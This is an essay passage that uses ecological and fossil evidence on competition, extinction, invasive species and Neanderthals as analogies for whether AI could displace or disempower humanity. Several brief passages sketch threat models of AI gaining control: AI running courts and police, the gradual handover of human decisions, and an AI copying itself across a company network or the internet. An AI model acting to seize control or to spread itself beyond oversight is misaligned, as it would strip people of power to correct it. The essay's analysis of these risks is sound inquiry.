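People and AI systems might need different things, as Gause's coexisting species did. People need food and water, while data centers need chips and a lot of electricity. But even a small overlap may still prevent coexistence if one side keeps growing. If the carrying capacity of species 1 rises from 100 to 1,000 while that of species 2 stays at 80, species 2 survives only if α₂₁ is below 0.08. For people to survive, the overlap would have to keep shrinking as AI grew, or reach zero for the things people need to live.

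Law could bring it to zero by reserving some land, water and energy for people. Gause found that a refuge could save *Paramecium* from a predator called *Didinium*. In clear liquid the predators ate every *Paramecium* and then starved. When he left oatmeal sediment at the bottom of the tube, some of the prey stayed there out of reach. After six days the predators had died out in 8 of 25 tubes, leaving only prey. But the refuge didn't always work, and in another experiment the predators ate all the prey in 4 of 30 tubes within two days.

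Regulation could work like Hutchinson's predator, which holds back one competitor and leaves room for another. A fixed tax on automation narrows the competitive gap between people and machines, but machines can improve enough to cancel its effect. A tax that rises as the human share of income falls would help people more as their need grew. But governments would have to keep raising it even as they came to depend on AI companies for revenue.

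The storage effect would require good years for people, perhaps because AI systems fail or lose public trust, and a way to keep the gains from them. Savings, land and practical skills could all store those gains. Skills may be the weakest of the three if, as in Lo and Zhao's model, more reliable AI leaves fewer people able to manage without it.

Human work might also become more valuable as it becomes rarer. Some buyers pay extra for handmade furniture because most furniture comes from factories. This effect could help prevent complete displacement because it gets stronger as people lose work to AI, but it may support only a small number of furniture makers.

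One species could also come to help the other instead of competing with it. In the equations, α₂₁ would then be negative, meaning that each member of species 1 lets the environment support more of species 2. AI that improves harvests or cures diseases would do this for humans. The benefit would last only while somebody had a reason to use AI that way, and people would have less power to insist on it if they had lost their income and political influence.

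These mechanisms affect whether people survive and how many resources they have, but none guarantees that people would have control. Gorillas lack control even where rangers protect them. If AI systems ran the courts and the police, a refuge for people would last only as long as those systems enforced its boundaries.

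## Clams, brachiopods and mass extinctions

Gause's contests between single-celled animals lasted weeks, and Park's between beetles lasted up to five years. Fossils cover hundreds of millions of years, and Darwin thought they recorded a long series of competitive victories. In the *Origin* he wrote that the inhabitants of each period had "beaten their predecessors in the race for life". Raup (1995) explains in *The Role of Extinction in Evolution* that Darwin also doubted that mass extinctions had happened. He thought groups died out slowly and seemed to vanish suddenly only because layers of rock were missing.

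If Darwin was right, fossils should provide good evidence that better competitors eventually replace worse ones. For more than a century, the usual example was clams replacing brachiopods.

### The double wedge

Brachiopods look like clams, with two shells, but are only distantly related to them. Most live on the seabed, and they filter their food from seawater. Clams are bivalves, as are mussels, oysters and scallops. Brachiopods are very common in rocks more than 252 million years old, and bivalves are far more common in younger ones. Only 394 living species of brachiopod are known, according to *Ancient brachiopods were evolving new shell shapes*, compared with more than 50,000 species of mollusc, the larger group that includes bivalves.

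The naturalist Louis Agassiz wrote in 1857 that "every zoologist acknowledges the inferiority" of brachiopods to bivalves, a remark quoted in the blog post *ships that pass in night* (2011). Agassiz rejected evolution, so this ranking was older than any theory of how bivalves had displaced brachiopods. Later biologists proposed that because bivalves can burrow more deeply and live in more kinds of places, they gradually took the brachiopods' food and space. On a chart, brachiopods would then form a wedge that narrows toward the present, and bivalves one that widens.

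In *Clams and brachiopods*, Gould and Calloway (1980) counted genera (groups of closely related species) of bivalves and brachiopods through geological time. If bivalves had been pushing brachiopods out, brachiopods should have declined when bivalves increased. But when Gould and Calloway plotted the periods before and after the end-Permian extinction separately, the two groups rose and fell together in both. This was still true after they removed each group's long-term trend.

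Gould and Calloway called bivalves and brachiopods "ships that pass in the night". The apparent replacement of brachiopods by bivalves came from one event, the end-Permian extinction 252 million years ago. It killed an estimated 80% to 96% of marine species and hit brachiopods much harder than bivalves. Afterward bivalves kept increasing and brachiopods held steady, but from new starting points.

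They noted that this result could be biased, because a period that left a lot of rock also left a lot of fossils of both groups. This could make the groups appear to rise and fall together, hiding a modest amount of competition.

### Growing together while competing

The paleontologist Jack Sepkoski had a more basic objection, that competitors can also increase together. In *Modeling bivalve diversification*, Miller and Sepkoski had already reported that bivalves usually diversified slowly but did so in bursts after the end-Permian and end-Cretaceous extinctions, as if those events had removed rivals that were holding them back. In a chapter of *Evolutionary Paleobiology* (1996), Sepkoski modeled brachiopods and bivalves as direct competitors, using equations closely related to Lotka and Volterra's but with genera in place of individual animals.

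In an invented example, the sea can hold 100 genera of brachiopods alone or 150 of bivalves alone, and each genus of either kind adds equally to the crowding. In an empty sea, the number of genera in each group would grow by 3% per million years. With 90 brachiopod genera and 10 bivalve genera, brachiopods have stopped adding genera, while bivalves still add them at 1% per million years. The ratio of bivalve to brachiopod genera would take a little over 100 million years to rise from 1:9 to 1:3.

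Suppose a mass extinction kills 80% of the brachiopods and 40% of the bivalves. That leaves 18 brachiopods and 6 bivalves, so there is immediately one bivalve for every three brachiopods. Because the sea is nearly empty, both groups then grow for about 100 million years. Anyone comparing their numbers over that period would see them rise together, even though the model includes only competition and one mass extinction.

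So Gould and Calloway's correlations do not rule out competition. But a model that can produce the pattern doesn't show that competition did produce it, and two of the predictions from Sepkoski's version look wrong. Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, point out that it predicts a decline in brachiopods well before the end-Permian extinction and slower growth in bivalve diversity toward the present. In newer data, brachiopods were still diverse in the Permian, and bivalve diversity has increased rapidly over the last 66 million years.

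The same kind of model has better support among bryozoans, tiny animals that live in colonies on rocks and shells. When two colonies meet, one may grow over the other. Fossils sometimes preserve the result, so competition between bryozoans is visible in a way that it isn't between clams and brachiopods. *Competitive displacement among post-Paleozoic cyclostome and cheilostome bryozoans* reports that a competitive model matches the rise of one group and the decline of the other, provided the model also includes a mass extinction about as large as the end-Cretaceous one.

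### An interaction after all?

In 2015 Lee Hsiang Liow, Trond Reitan and Paul Harnik published a paper arguing that clams and brachiopods were "more than ships that pass in the night". They estimated how quickly genera of each group had appeared and died out since the Ordovician period, almost 500 million years ago, and corrected for gaps in the fossil record. They then examined whether changes in one rate tended to come before changes in another, using equations for quantities that vary randomly around an average.

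Liow, Reitan and Harnik tried five environmental measures, and none had a detectable effect on bivalves or brachiopods. But when bivalves died out faster, new brachiopod genera later appeared faster. They concluded that bivalves had been suppressing brachiopod evolution.

Guo and colleagues doubt this because, in the same analysis, brachiopod extinctions were also followed by more new brachiopods. Both groups suffered in mass extinctions and recovered afterward, so it is hard to tell whether brachiopods were responding to the loss of bivalves or just recovering. Reitan and Liow later analyzed all the rates together and still found the effect. But in their best model, bivalve extinctions also caused brachiopod extinctions, the opposite of what we would expect if the two groups competed.

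Guo and colleagues made their own estimates from more than 330,000 fossil records of 2,484 bivalve genera and 3,427 brachiopod genera. They rechecked the names and dates for the Permian, Triassic and Jurassic, then tested which of many factors were associated with the appearance and loss of genera. They found that brachiopods died out at almost twice the rate of bivalves in the end-Permian extinction, which eliminated several whole orders of brachiopods. By the middle to late Jurassic, the surviving orders had as many genera as they had in the Permian.

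When there were many kinds of bivalves, fewer new brachiopods appeared, which probably reflects both groups recovering from a mass extinction rather than competition between them. Fewer new bivalves appeared at those times too, and the pattern showed up only in stretches of time that included a mass extinction. Temperature was one of the few factors that affected the two groups differently. The sea was extremely hot just after the extinction, and bivalves diversified at once, while brachiopods took about two million years longer and did best after the water had cooled.

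This is good evidence against competition in the first 100 million years after the extinction. It is weaker evidence for later periods, because the detailed tests stop at the end of the Jurassic and the gap between the groups has widened most since then. Guo and colleagues say they don't know what held brachiopods back after that, and Michael Benton, a co-author, says in the University of Bristol's *Shell life species not competitors as they adjusted to Earth’s largest extinction* that he is sure "we haven't said the last word". Competition is therefore still a possible explanation for the later periods.

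Competition on a single patch of seabed is easier to demonstrate. Guo and colleagues describe experiments by Charles Thayer in which mussels killed off brachiopods faster, especially when cages kept predators away. But predators are normally present, larvae settle largely by chance, and in some places today brachiopods greatly outnumber bivalves, so a local advantage can make little difference to the history of a whole group.

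### Bullets, fair games and wanton extinction

The paleontologist David Raup asked in a 1991 book whether species die out because of bad genes or bad luck. He described three processes that might determine which species go extinct.

- In a **field of bullets**, death is random. Nothing about a species affects its chances.
- In a **fair game**, the species that die are those that cope worst with ordinary conditions, including their competitors. Darwin thought extinction usually worked like this.
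- In **wanton extinction**, some traits do help species survive, but they aren't the traits that helped in ordinary times.

Raup (1981), in *Extinction*, tested whether chance alone could account for the loss of large groups. Chance alone is a poor explanation, because a group with many species is unlikely to lose all of them through separate accidents.

The dinosaurs show how unlikely. Raup gives figures for western North America, where 50 of 117 genera of land and freshwater vertebrates died out at or near the end of the Cretaceous. That is 43%. If every genus had the same 43% chance, the probability of losing all 22 dinosaur genera would be

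0.43²² ≈ 0.000000009,

or about one in 100 million. Something about dinosaurs clearly made them more vulnerable. The same figures give much less support to the idea that mammals were especially tough. Eight of 24 mammal genera died out, which is 33%, and with so few genera the difference from 43% could easily be luck.

David Jablonski's work on marine mollusks is the best-known evidence for wanton extinction. In 1986 he compared survival among snails and bivalves of the Gulf and Atlantic coasts of the United States during ordinary times in the late Cretaceous with survival in the mass extinction that ended the period. In ordinary times, a genus lasted longer if it had many species and those species were widespread. Species whose larvae drift and feed in the plankton also tended to last longer, since they could spread farther. None of these traits made a detectable difference in the mass extinction,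 but genera with a wide overall range survived better. A genus with one local species in America and another in Europe could therefore do better than a genus with several species that were all widespread along the American coast.

In *Mass extinctions and macroevolution*, Jablonski (2005) also compares burrowing bivalves, such as cockles, with bivalves that live on the surface, such as scallops. For 140 million years before the end of the Cretaceous, burrowing genera lasted significantly longer. In each of the last three great mass extinctions, the two kinds died out at about the same rate, though his figures for the end-Permian extinction were preliminary.

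A wide geographic range has protected genera in most of the groups and mass extinctions that paleontologists have checked, but sea urchins at the end of the Cretaceous seem to be an exception. Traits also tend to occur together, so it is hard to identify which one mattered. Bryozoans with complex colonies, for example, did well in ordinary times and badly in early mass extinctions, but they also had smaller ranges.

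Raup argues that a species that has thrived for millions of years might die out suddenly because natural selection can prepare it only for dangers that come often enough. Trees that live with forest fires evolve ways to survive them, but no species evolves a defense against an asteroid that hits once in 100 million years. So he thinks killing off a widespread species usually takes a shock that is outside its experience, spreads over a large area, and comes too quickly for it to adapt or move away.

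Even so, the five largest mass extinctions account for only about 4% of the species that have died out in the past 600 million years. Darwin's fair game could explain many of the other extinctions. Raup thinks it may be fairly common when extinction rates are low, but says there is too little evidence to give it the importance Darwin did.

### Mammals and other newcomers

Raup notes in *Extinction* that mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for about 140 million years. People have proposed nearly every difference between the two as the reason mammals won, he writes, but there is no hard evidence that dinosaurs were inferior apart from their extinction. George Gaylord Simpson argued in *Tempo and Mode in Evolution* (1944) that one group usually dies out before another becomes abundant in its place. Ichthyosaurs, for instance, died out millions of years before whales took up a similar way of life.

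After the dinosaurs died out, mammals quickly evolved larger bodies. In 2019, Tyler Lyson and colleagues described fossils from Colorado suggesting that the largest mammals there reached about 50 kilograms within 700,000 years. Mammals had presumably been capable of evolving to this size for a long time, but dinosaurs already filled the roles of large animals. The advantage of already occupying a role is called incumbency.

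Michael Rosenzweig and Robert McCord explained in 1991 how a better-designed group could replace incumbents without driving them out. In their example, turtles that could pull their heads into their shells replaced earlier turtles that could not. This happened four or five times in different parts of the world, and each replacement took millions of years. Rosenzweig and McCord argued that the old species mostly died out for other reasons, and that whenever one did, the newcomers were more likely to produce the species that replaced it.

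Replacement can then go no faster than roles become vacant. Suppose each role becomes vacant once every four million years on average, which is Raup's estimate of how long a fossil species lasts, and the newcomers fill every vacancy. After t million years, the old group still holds a share of

e^(−t/4)

of the roles. It is down to half after 2.8 million years and to 1% after 18. A mass extinction that empties 76% of the roles, as the one at the end of the Cretaceous did for species, has the same effect as 5.7 million years of ordinary turnover.

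Rosenzweig and McCord called this evidence of long-term progress, but such progress doesn't require evolution to have a goal, only that newcomers have a lasting advantage in filling vacancies. Clams may not fit the idea well. Guo and colleagues note that if bivalves had become the new incumbents after the end-Permian extinction, they should have stopped brachiopods from recovering, but brachiopods did recover.

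### How often does competition win?

In 1996, Benton tried to count how often one family of four-limbed animals might have replaced another through competition. A new family counted as a possible case only if it overlapped with an older one in time and place, resembled it in size, diet and habitat, and rose as the older one declined. Only a small minority qualified. Most new families seem to have moved into ways of life that no other animals were using.

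This probably gives a fair picture of families, but the method could miss some competition. Two species might compete fiercely even if their families as a whole had different diets, and a fast replacement could leave no visible overlap. Fraser et al. (2021) note that rocks rarely preserve continuous, detailed evidence of how species interacted, so paleontologists have tended to study climate, which leaves a clearer record.

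The strongest opposing evidence, that competitors can drive a group extinct, comes from dogs. North America has had three main groups of dogs over the past 40 million years, and only the group that includes wolves and foxes survives. The continent had more than 30 dog species about 22 million years ago and has nine today. In 2015 Daniele Silvestro and colleagues tested whether climate, changes in body size or the number of competing carnivores best explained when dog species died out, and found that the number of competitors did. The two extinct groups lost species faster when there were more species of rival carnivores, including cats, which had arrived from Asia.

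Silvestro and colleagues also counted species rather than observing fights over prey, so some unmeasured change could have helped the cats and harmed the dogs. But they tested climate directly, and they didn't need a mass extinction to explain the result. So competition can probably eliminate whole groups of animals. The case doesn't show competition reaching a settled end, though, because the group of dogs that flourished after the first one disappeared also died out later.

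### People as incumbents

People are incumbents in almost every role that AI might take. Rosenzweig and McCord's research on turtles suggests that incumbency protects them less than the competition equations imply, because incumbents keep their roles only until they lose them and don't get them back.

Many workers may have only this weaker protection. Suppose an employer never dismisses anyone, but gives the work to software whenever someone leaves. If people stay for four years on average, the turtle calculation applies with years in place of millions of years. Half the jobs are gone after 2.8 years and 99% after 18, which harms the people who would have been hired into them.

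Shocks would speed this up, and there are signs that they already do. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that most of the routine jobs the United States has lost since the mid-1980s disappeared in or around recessions. Employers cut the jobs when business was bad and didn't restore them when it improved. Similarly, Raup writes that reefs have collapsed several times and that different organisms, from sponges to corals, rebuilt them each time. *Mass extinctions and their rebounds* reports that the range of roles in nature tends to survive even when a great many species die out. An economy could likewise recover from a crisis with all its industries intact and far fewer people working in them.

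Property is harder to take over this way, because when owners die, it can pass to their heirs instead of being left unclaimed. Political power is in between, because officials leave office regularly but voters or other officials choose their successors.

Whether a shock would help people or AI depends on the kind of shock. Jablonski's mollusks are a reason not to assume that whichever does ordinary work better would also be more likely to survive a disaster. People live on every continent, and some could feed themselves without electricity. AI systems depend on advanced chips from a small number of factories, so a war or solar storm that wrecked those factories and the power grid would probably set AI back further than people. A pandemic would harm people directly, but it would also kill some of the people AI currently needs to keep running. A financial crisis would hurt AI companies that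 had borrowed heavily, but it would also give other firms a reason to cut staff.

AI could also be the shock. It is outside human experience, it is spreading around the world, and it may be moving too fast for people to adapt. Raup thinks a shock must meet these conditions to kill off a widespread species, and he allows that it could be biological rather than physical. Unlike the ammonites, though, people can discuss a threat in advance and try to slow it down.

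### Slow contests and fast ones

Disasters had so much influence in the fossil record partly because competition was so slow. In the invented example, bivalves gained on brachiopods by about 1% per million years. At that rate, going from 1% of all genera to 99% would take about 920 million years. Raup estimates that an event that kills at least 65% of species happens once every 100 million years on average, so about nine would interrupt the competition.

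With the 50% yearly advantage considered earlier, an AI system would need only 18 years. The chance of a comparable extinction in that time is about one in five million. Recessions and wars are much more frequent, but they would have to reverse the advantage to stop the process.

The rivals in these studies were also fairly evenly matched. Brachiopods and bivalves have lived in the same oceans for more than 450 million years, and a hopelessly outclassed group would have died out too quickly for researchers to trace its decline. If AI systems became far more capable than people at everything, as Hendrycks expects, the history of these two groups would be a poor guide to the outcome.

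Fast contests also leave the poorest fossil record. In most rocks, a layer as thick as a finger can represent thousands of years. If one species wiped out another in a century, the older species would stop appearing and the newer one would start, a pattern Simpson took as evidence that competition had played no part. The low count of competitive replacements may therefore be accurate for slow contests between similar animals but miss many of the fast, one-sided ones, which are most like what people fear from AI.

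## Introduced species and the Neanderthals

The fossil record rarely captures fast competition between species, but biologists have watched many cases over the past few centuries because people have carried animals and plants around the world. Introduced species are among the closest natural comparisons to a capable newcomer arriving among long-established residents. Another is the arrival of modern humans in Europe, where Neanderthals had lived for hundreds of thousands of years.

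Most introduced species are not known to do much harm. In *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, written for IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews biodiversity research, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) count more than 37,000 species that have established themselves somewhere new with human help. Researchers have documented harm from about 3,500 of them, just under a tenth, and only these count as "invasive". Comparing AI to an invasive species, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, therefore assumes that AI belongs in the harmful tenth. But Roy and colleagues think 3,500 is probably an underestimate. Some species also begin to spread only long after they arrive.

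### Do newcomers win by competing?

In *Biotic Globalization*, Davis (2003) concluded that competition from introduced species is unlikely to be a common cause of extinction, either worldwide or in most local communities. He thought habitat loss and interactions such as predation were more dangerous.

Gurevitch and Padilla (2004), in *Are invasive species a major cause of extinctions?*, doubted the evidence against introduced species in general. They searched the Red List, the main international database of threatened species, and found that fewer than 2% of the 762 species recorded as extinct because of human activities had an alien species listed as a cause. They also warned that invasions and extinctions can share a cause. When people clear a forest, native plants decline and weeds move in, whether or not the weeds do any harm. An invader present when a native species dies out may therefore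 be the main cause of the extinction or have played no part in it.

The 2% figure was misleading. Clavero and García-Berthou (2005), in *Invasive species are a leading cause of animal extinctions*, pointed out that the database's searchable list of causes covered only 39 of the 762 species and none of the 129 extinct birds. They read the animal entries and found causes for 170 extinctions, more than half of which involved invasive species. Later counts, including one in *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species*, were also far above 2%.

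| Source | Extinctions considered | Invasive species among the causes | Invasive species the only cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurevitch and Padilla | 762 species | under 2% | not given |
| Clavero and García-Berthou | 170 animals with known causes | 54% | 20% |
| *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* | 782 animals | 33% | not given |
| *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* | 153 plants | 25% | not given |
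| Roy and colleagues | recorded animal and plant extinctions | 60% | 16% |

These totals combine every kind of harm. In Roy and colleagues' breakdown, competition accounts for 24% of the ways invasive species harm native ones, habitat change for 27%, predation for 18% and plant-eating for 12%. But competition seems to cause far fewer extinctions than its share would suggest. *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* reports that alien predators are far more likely than alien competitors to wipe out a native species.

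One reason is that predators can keep killing a species after it becomes rare. Suppose a bird population would grow by 10% a year if left alone, and introduced rats eat 15% of the birds each year. The population then shrinks by 6.5% a year (1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935) and halves about every ten years. The rats also eat seeds and insects, so they don't starve as the birds disappear. Something like this probably happened on Lord Howe Island, off Australia, where a songbird called the robust white-eye was common until black rats arrived in 1918. The chytrid fungus can likewise kill off a frog species because it survives on other hosts.

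A competitor often does less harm to a resident species as the resident becomes rare, because the surviving residents no longer crowd each other. According to the competition equations, this helps the resident only if the two species' needs differ enough.

### New Zealand's plants

Plants are the best test of competition because an introduced plant doesn't eat its neighbors. People have brought about 22,000 non-native plant species to New Zealand, according to The New York Times (2008), and 2,069 now grow wild, more than the number of native species. Yet the ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines (2008) found only three documented extinctions of native plants there.

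Sax and Gaines found a similar pattern on other oceanic islands, where introduced animals had wiped out many native animals but introduced plants had wiped out few native plants. The number of plant species growing wild on many of these islands had risen steadily throughout the records and showed no sign of leveling off. An island can apparently hold many more plant species than it used to, which counts against the idea that every introduced species must replace an existing one.

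But a species can survive and still lose most of its numbers, as the competition equations showed. Ricciardi (2004) made a similar point about animals in *Assessing species invasions as a cause of extinction*, a reply to Gurevitch and Padilla. Zebra mussels, which came to North America in the 1980s, settle on the shells of native mussels and interfere with their metabolism. They had not yet driven any species extinct worldwide, but Ricciardi estimated that they had increased the rate of local extinctions tenfold. Native mussels survived better when zebra mussels were removed from their shells, so the zebra mussels were causing at least some of the harm.

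### Species that are already doomed

The missing extinctions might also be on their way. David Tilman, Robert May, Clarence Lehman and Martin Nowak (1994) used the term "extinction debt" for extinctions that past damage has made inevitable but that have not happened yet. Their model was about habitat destruction. It divides a landscape into many small sites, each with room for one plant. For the strongest competitor, the share of sites it occupies, p, changes at the rate

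dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − mp,

where c is how fast the species colonizes empty sites, m is its death rate and D is the share of sites that people have destroyed.

Suppose a tree lives for 50 years on average, so m is 0.02 per year, and c is 0.025. In an undamaged landscape it settles at 1 − m/c, or 20% of sites. If people then destroy a random quarter of the landscape, the tree still occupies 15% of the original sites, and a visitor would see plenty of healthy trees. But so many of its seeds now land on ruined ground that deaths outnumber new trees. The population falls by half in about 180 years, by 90% in 940 years and by 99% in 2,600.

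In this model, the best competitor dies out first. Tilman and his colleagues assumed that species good at holding ground are poor at reaching new ground, so weaker competitors survive by spreading faster. Being the better competitor therefore doesn't protect a species when its surroundings change.

An introduced plant that permanently takes over ground could have much the same effect as destroying that ground. Most of New Zealand's introduced plants have been there for less than 200 years, only a few generations for a long-lived tree. *Alien plant invasions and native plant extinctions* also says that there is too little suitable data, and that people who clear invasive plants may be preventing the extinctions that researchers are looking for. Sax and Gaines regarded extinction debt as a real possibility.

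We can find out by measuring decline instead of waiting for extinction. A doomed tree species should already be declining, with few seedlings among the old trunks. Likewise, if employers in an occupation stop hiring trainees, experienced workers may keep their jobs for decades, and employment figures will look reassuring long after the decline has begun.

Extinction debt, however, depends on the equilibrium assumption. Calling the tree doomed means that its population would settle at zero if today's conditions lasted for centuries. If people restored the landscape after 180 years, the surviving trees would start to spread again. Someone who says that people are already doomed to lose to AI, although they seem to be doing well, makes the same assumption and has to explain why nobody will change the conditions in time.

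### Harm without competition

Even if no extinctions are still to come, the rarity of competitive exclusion is little comfort, because newcomers can do harm in many other ways. Introduced beavers dam streams and flood the land, which affects many species they neither eat nor compete with. On Christmas Island, introduced yellow crazy ants reduced the number of native red crabs, which let another invader, the giant African land snail, multiply.

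AI could affect people in similar ways. AI-run businesses might outbid people for energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and they might also change courts and markets until people could no longer use them effectively. Fraud is closer to predation, because the fraudster gains directly from the victim's loss and can move on when the victim has nothing left.

The effects also vary from place to place. In the Black Sea, a comb jelly called the sea walnut ate so much of the anchovies' food that it contributed to a collapse in the anchovy population, but Roy and colleagues say this did not happen in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea. A single outcome, good or bad, is therefore a poor basis for predicting what a newcomer will do elsewhere.

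Over the past century, 88% of attempts to eradicate invasive species on 998 islands succeeded. Most attempts failed in the sea, where water carries animals and larvae from place to place. By analogy, an AI system that is copying itself inside one company's network would be easier to remove than one that has spread across the internet.

### Replacement by luck and migration

Neanderthals disappeared roughly 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans for thousands of years. Many researchers have assumed that modern humans had an advantage, such as better tools or language, and have tried to identify it. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, asked whether an advantage was necessary.

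In their model, Europe and the Levant hold a fixed number of bands, all Neanderthal at first. At each step a random band dies out and a copy of another replaces it, regardless of species, as with the trees in Hubbell's theory. The species differ only in that a band of modern humans occasionally arrives from Africa and has a chance of filling the vacancy.

The Neanderthals always disappear eventually, because modern humans keep arriving in Europe even if earlier arrivals die out, while no new Neanderthals arrive to replace those who die out. With 100 bands in Europe, the descendants of a band that gains a foothold have a 1% chance of eventually filling the continent. After 100 such footholds, the chance that at least one lineage succeeds is 63%, and after 500 it is over 99%.

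Kolodny and Feldman compared their model with an overlap of 12,000 years. If Europe held 5,000 people in bands of 50, the model would need more time than that only if each territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. So luck and migration could have been enough to replace the Neanderthals. But this is a weak test, because nobody knows how often territories changed hands, and a model that passes may still be wrong.

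They suggested looking for signs that modern humans had become fairly common in the region and then declined. Such a decline often happens by luck, but it would be very unlikely if modern humans had a strong advantage. Genetic evidence gives the idea some support. In 2024 Liming Li and colleagues reported that the two species had interbred repeatedly over the past 200,000 years, long before modern humans took over. But modern humans may also have gained an advantage only late in that period.

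Small differences in fitness hardly matter in the model. In small populations, luck can outweigh a difference of 0.1% or perhaps even 1%, so Neanderthals could have been slightly fitter and still disappeared. Population size matters much more, and when Africa held ten times as many bands as Europe and migrants moved equally often in both directions, the Neanderthals won only about a tenth of the time.

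Something similar could happen in an economy. A town might have 100 equally good shops, some run by people and some by AI. Shops close at random, and the remaining ones open branches in the empty buildings. If outside investors occasionally open an AI-run shop and nobody from outside ever opens a human-run one, AI will eventually run every shop. The argument that AI will displace humans would then not need Hendrycks's premise that AIs are fitter.

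But this version of the argument depends more on stable conditions than his does. The model keeps the number of bands and the rate of migration fixed for as long as replacement takes, and doubling the number of bands makes it take about four times as long. If new human-run shops also came to the town from outside, neither kind would disappear for good.

### Small populations and their own bad luck

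Neanderthals might have died out without competition. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction*, Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthals on their own, using the birth and death rates of modern hunter-gatherers. The simulated populations started with 50 to 5,000 individuals, and each simulation ran for up to 10,000 years.

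Inbreeding alone endangered only the populations of 50. Allee effects, which are the difficulties that come with being few, were more dangerous. People in a small population may struggle to find a mate, for example, or enough partners for a hunt. In the model, the share of women who give birth in a year is

0.33 × N / (N + A),

where N is the population and A is the strength of the effect. With no Allee effect, a woman has a child every three years. If N is 1,000 and A is 301, the share drops to 25%, which is a child every four years. At that strength all ten simulated populations died out.

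Four years between births is common among living hunter-gatherers, which Vaesen and colleagues take as a sign that the required effect is realistic. But it could also mean that the model overstates the risk of extinction, since people with four-year intervals have survived. The population in a second model, from *Living on the edge*, is about as fragile. A fall of less than 1.5% in the survival of the youngest children leads to extinction within 2,000 years. The results are also evidence against a devastating disease as the cause, because it would have killed off the Neanderthals faster than the archaeological record suggests.

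Timing is the biggest problem for an explanation based on bad luck alone. Neanderthal populations had been small for about 400,000 years. If they were equally likely to die out in any 10,000-year period, the chance that they did so just as modern humans were arriving is about one in 40. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that modern humans sped up the extinction by settling between Neanderthal groups and cutting them off from one another. This would also harm residents without outcompeting them. But some groups were isolated anyway. In 2024 Ludovic Slimak and colleagues described a late Neanderthal from southern France whose lineage seems to have had no genetic exchange with other Neanderthals for about 50,000 years.

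With eight billion people, humanity is in no danger from this kind of bad luck, but smaller groups within it might be. An occupation that shrinks too far can lose its teachers and suppliers, as farm horses lost their blacksmiths and harness makers, and then shrink even faster.

### The case for competition

Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, reached a different conclusion. His model simulates the two species spreading, competing and interbreeding across a map where temperature and vegetation change as they did in the last ice age. He ran it repeatedly with different settings to see which reproduced the extinction.

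Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but did not eliminate the Neanderthals as a whole. Their extinction was realistic only when modern humans were considerably better at using scarce food. Interbreeding contributed only slightly, according to the paper's highlights, which SelfAwarePatterns' *Maybe we wiped Neanderthals out after all* (2020) reproduces.

Timmermann may disagree with Kolodny and Feldman partly because of how they built their models. Kolodny and Feldman follow individual bands, so luck matters. Models of how populations spread across a map usually track average densities, in which good and bad luck cancel out. Such a model would need an advantage, or something else that favors one side, to make a species disappear. Timmermann's result is good evidence that climate alone was not enough to wipe out the Neanderthals, but weaker evidence that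 competition was necessary.

The climate in his model changed sharply and repeatedly, but modern humans outcompeted Neanderthals because their assumed advantage in finding food lasted through the changes. This fits Hutchinson's view that one long-lived species can exclude another if it copes with the whole range of conditions.

### Absorption

Neanderthals also left descendants. Most people outside Africa have about 2% Neanderthal DNA. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, propose that interbreeding alone could explain the disappearance. In their model, small groups of modern humans repeatedly join Neanderthal communities and have children there. The Debrief reports their estimate that this could have replaced almost all Neanderthal DNA in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

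If newcomers contribute 1% of the genes in each 25-year generation, the Neanderthal share after n generations is 0.99ⁿ. It falls to 1% after 458 generations, or about 11,500 years. At 0.5% per generation, it takes about 23,000 years. Neither group has to outcompete the other, but the model requires an unlimited supply of newcomers and gene flow mainly in one direction.

Ancient DNA doesn't fit this explanation very well. In 2018 Mateja Hajdinjak and colleagues examined the genomes of five late Neanderthals, most of whom lived when modern humans may already have reached Europe, and found no recent modern human ancestry. Other groups could have been different, but if absorption was the main cause, Neanderthals who lived so late would probably show some sign of it.

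People could lose control to AI in a comparable way, without anyone deciding that they should. If an organization hands 1% of its remaining human decisions to software every month, people will make only half as many decisions after about six years and a tenth as many after 19.

### What happened to gorillas

Writers on AI risk often compare humanity's future to the present situation of gorillas. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate might come to depend on a more intelligent machine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019).

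Competitive exclusion is a poor description of what happened to gorillas. People rarely want the leaves and stems that gorillas eat. They hunt gorillas for meat and clear their forests for farms, timber and mines, and the Ebola virus has killed thousands more. In 2018 Samantha Strindberg and colleagues estimated that western equatorial Africa had about 360,000 gorillas and that the population was falling by 2.7% a year, a rate that would halve it about every 25 years. So the comparison with gorillas mostly describes predation, disease and habitat change. Farming does take land that gorillas could use, but farmers would want it even if no gorillas lived there.

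Bostrom and Russell's gorilla comparison is mainly about control, and it holds even where gorillas are doing well. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, largely because people decided to protect them. If people stopped paying for rangers and vets, the gorillas could do nothing about it. The comparison requires only that one side can do great harm to the other and that the other cannot stop it, so it doesn't assume an equilibrium or a goal in evolution.

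It is less clear that intelligence explains the difference in power. People have shared Africa with gorillas for about 300,000 years, probably with brains much like ours for most of that time, but gorillas became endangered only recently. Guns, roads, global trade and a much larger human population endangered them. A long harmless record would therefore prove little about AI, as with the bacteria that evolved to use citrate. Unlike gorillas, though, people can decide how much money, machinery and legal authority to give to AI.

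Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* raises the hope that machines, which don't need oxygen or organic food, might mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to us. But machines without those needs would also have no reason of their own to protect the air or farmland. Loggers similarly don't need gorillas' food, and they destroy it when they cut down the forest.

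## A theorem and an experiment on populations of AI agents

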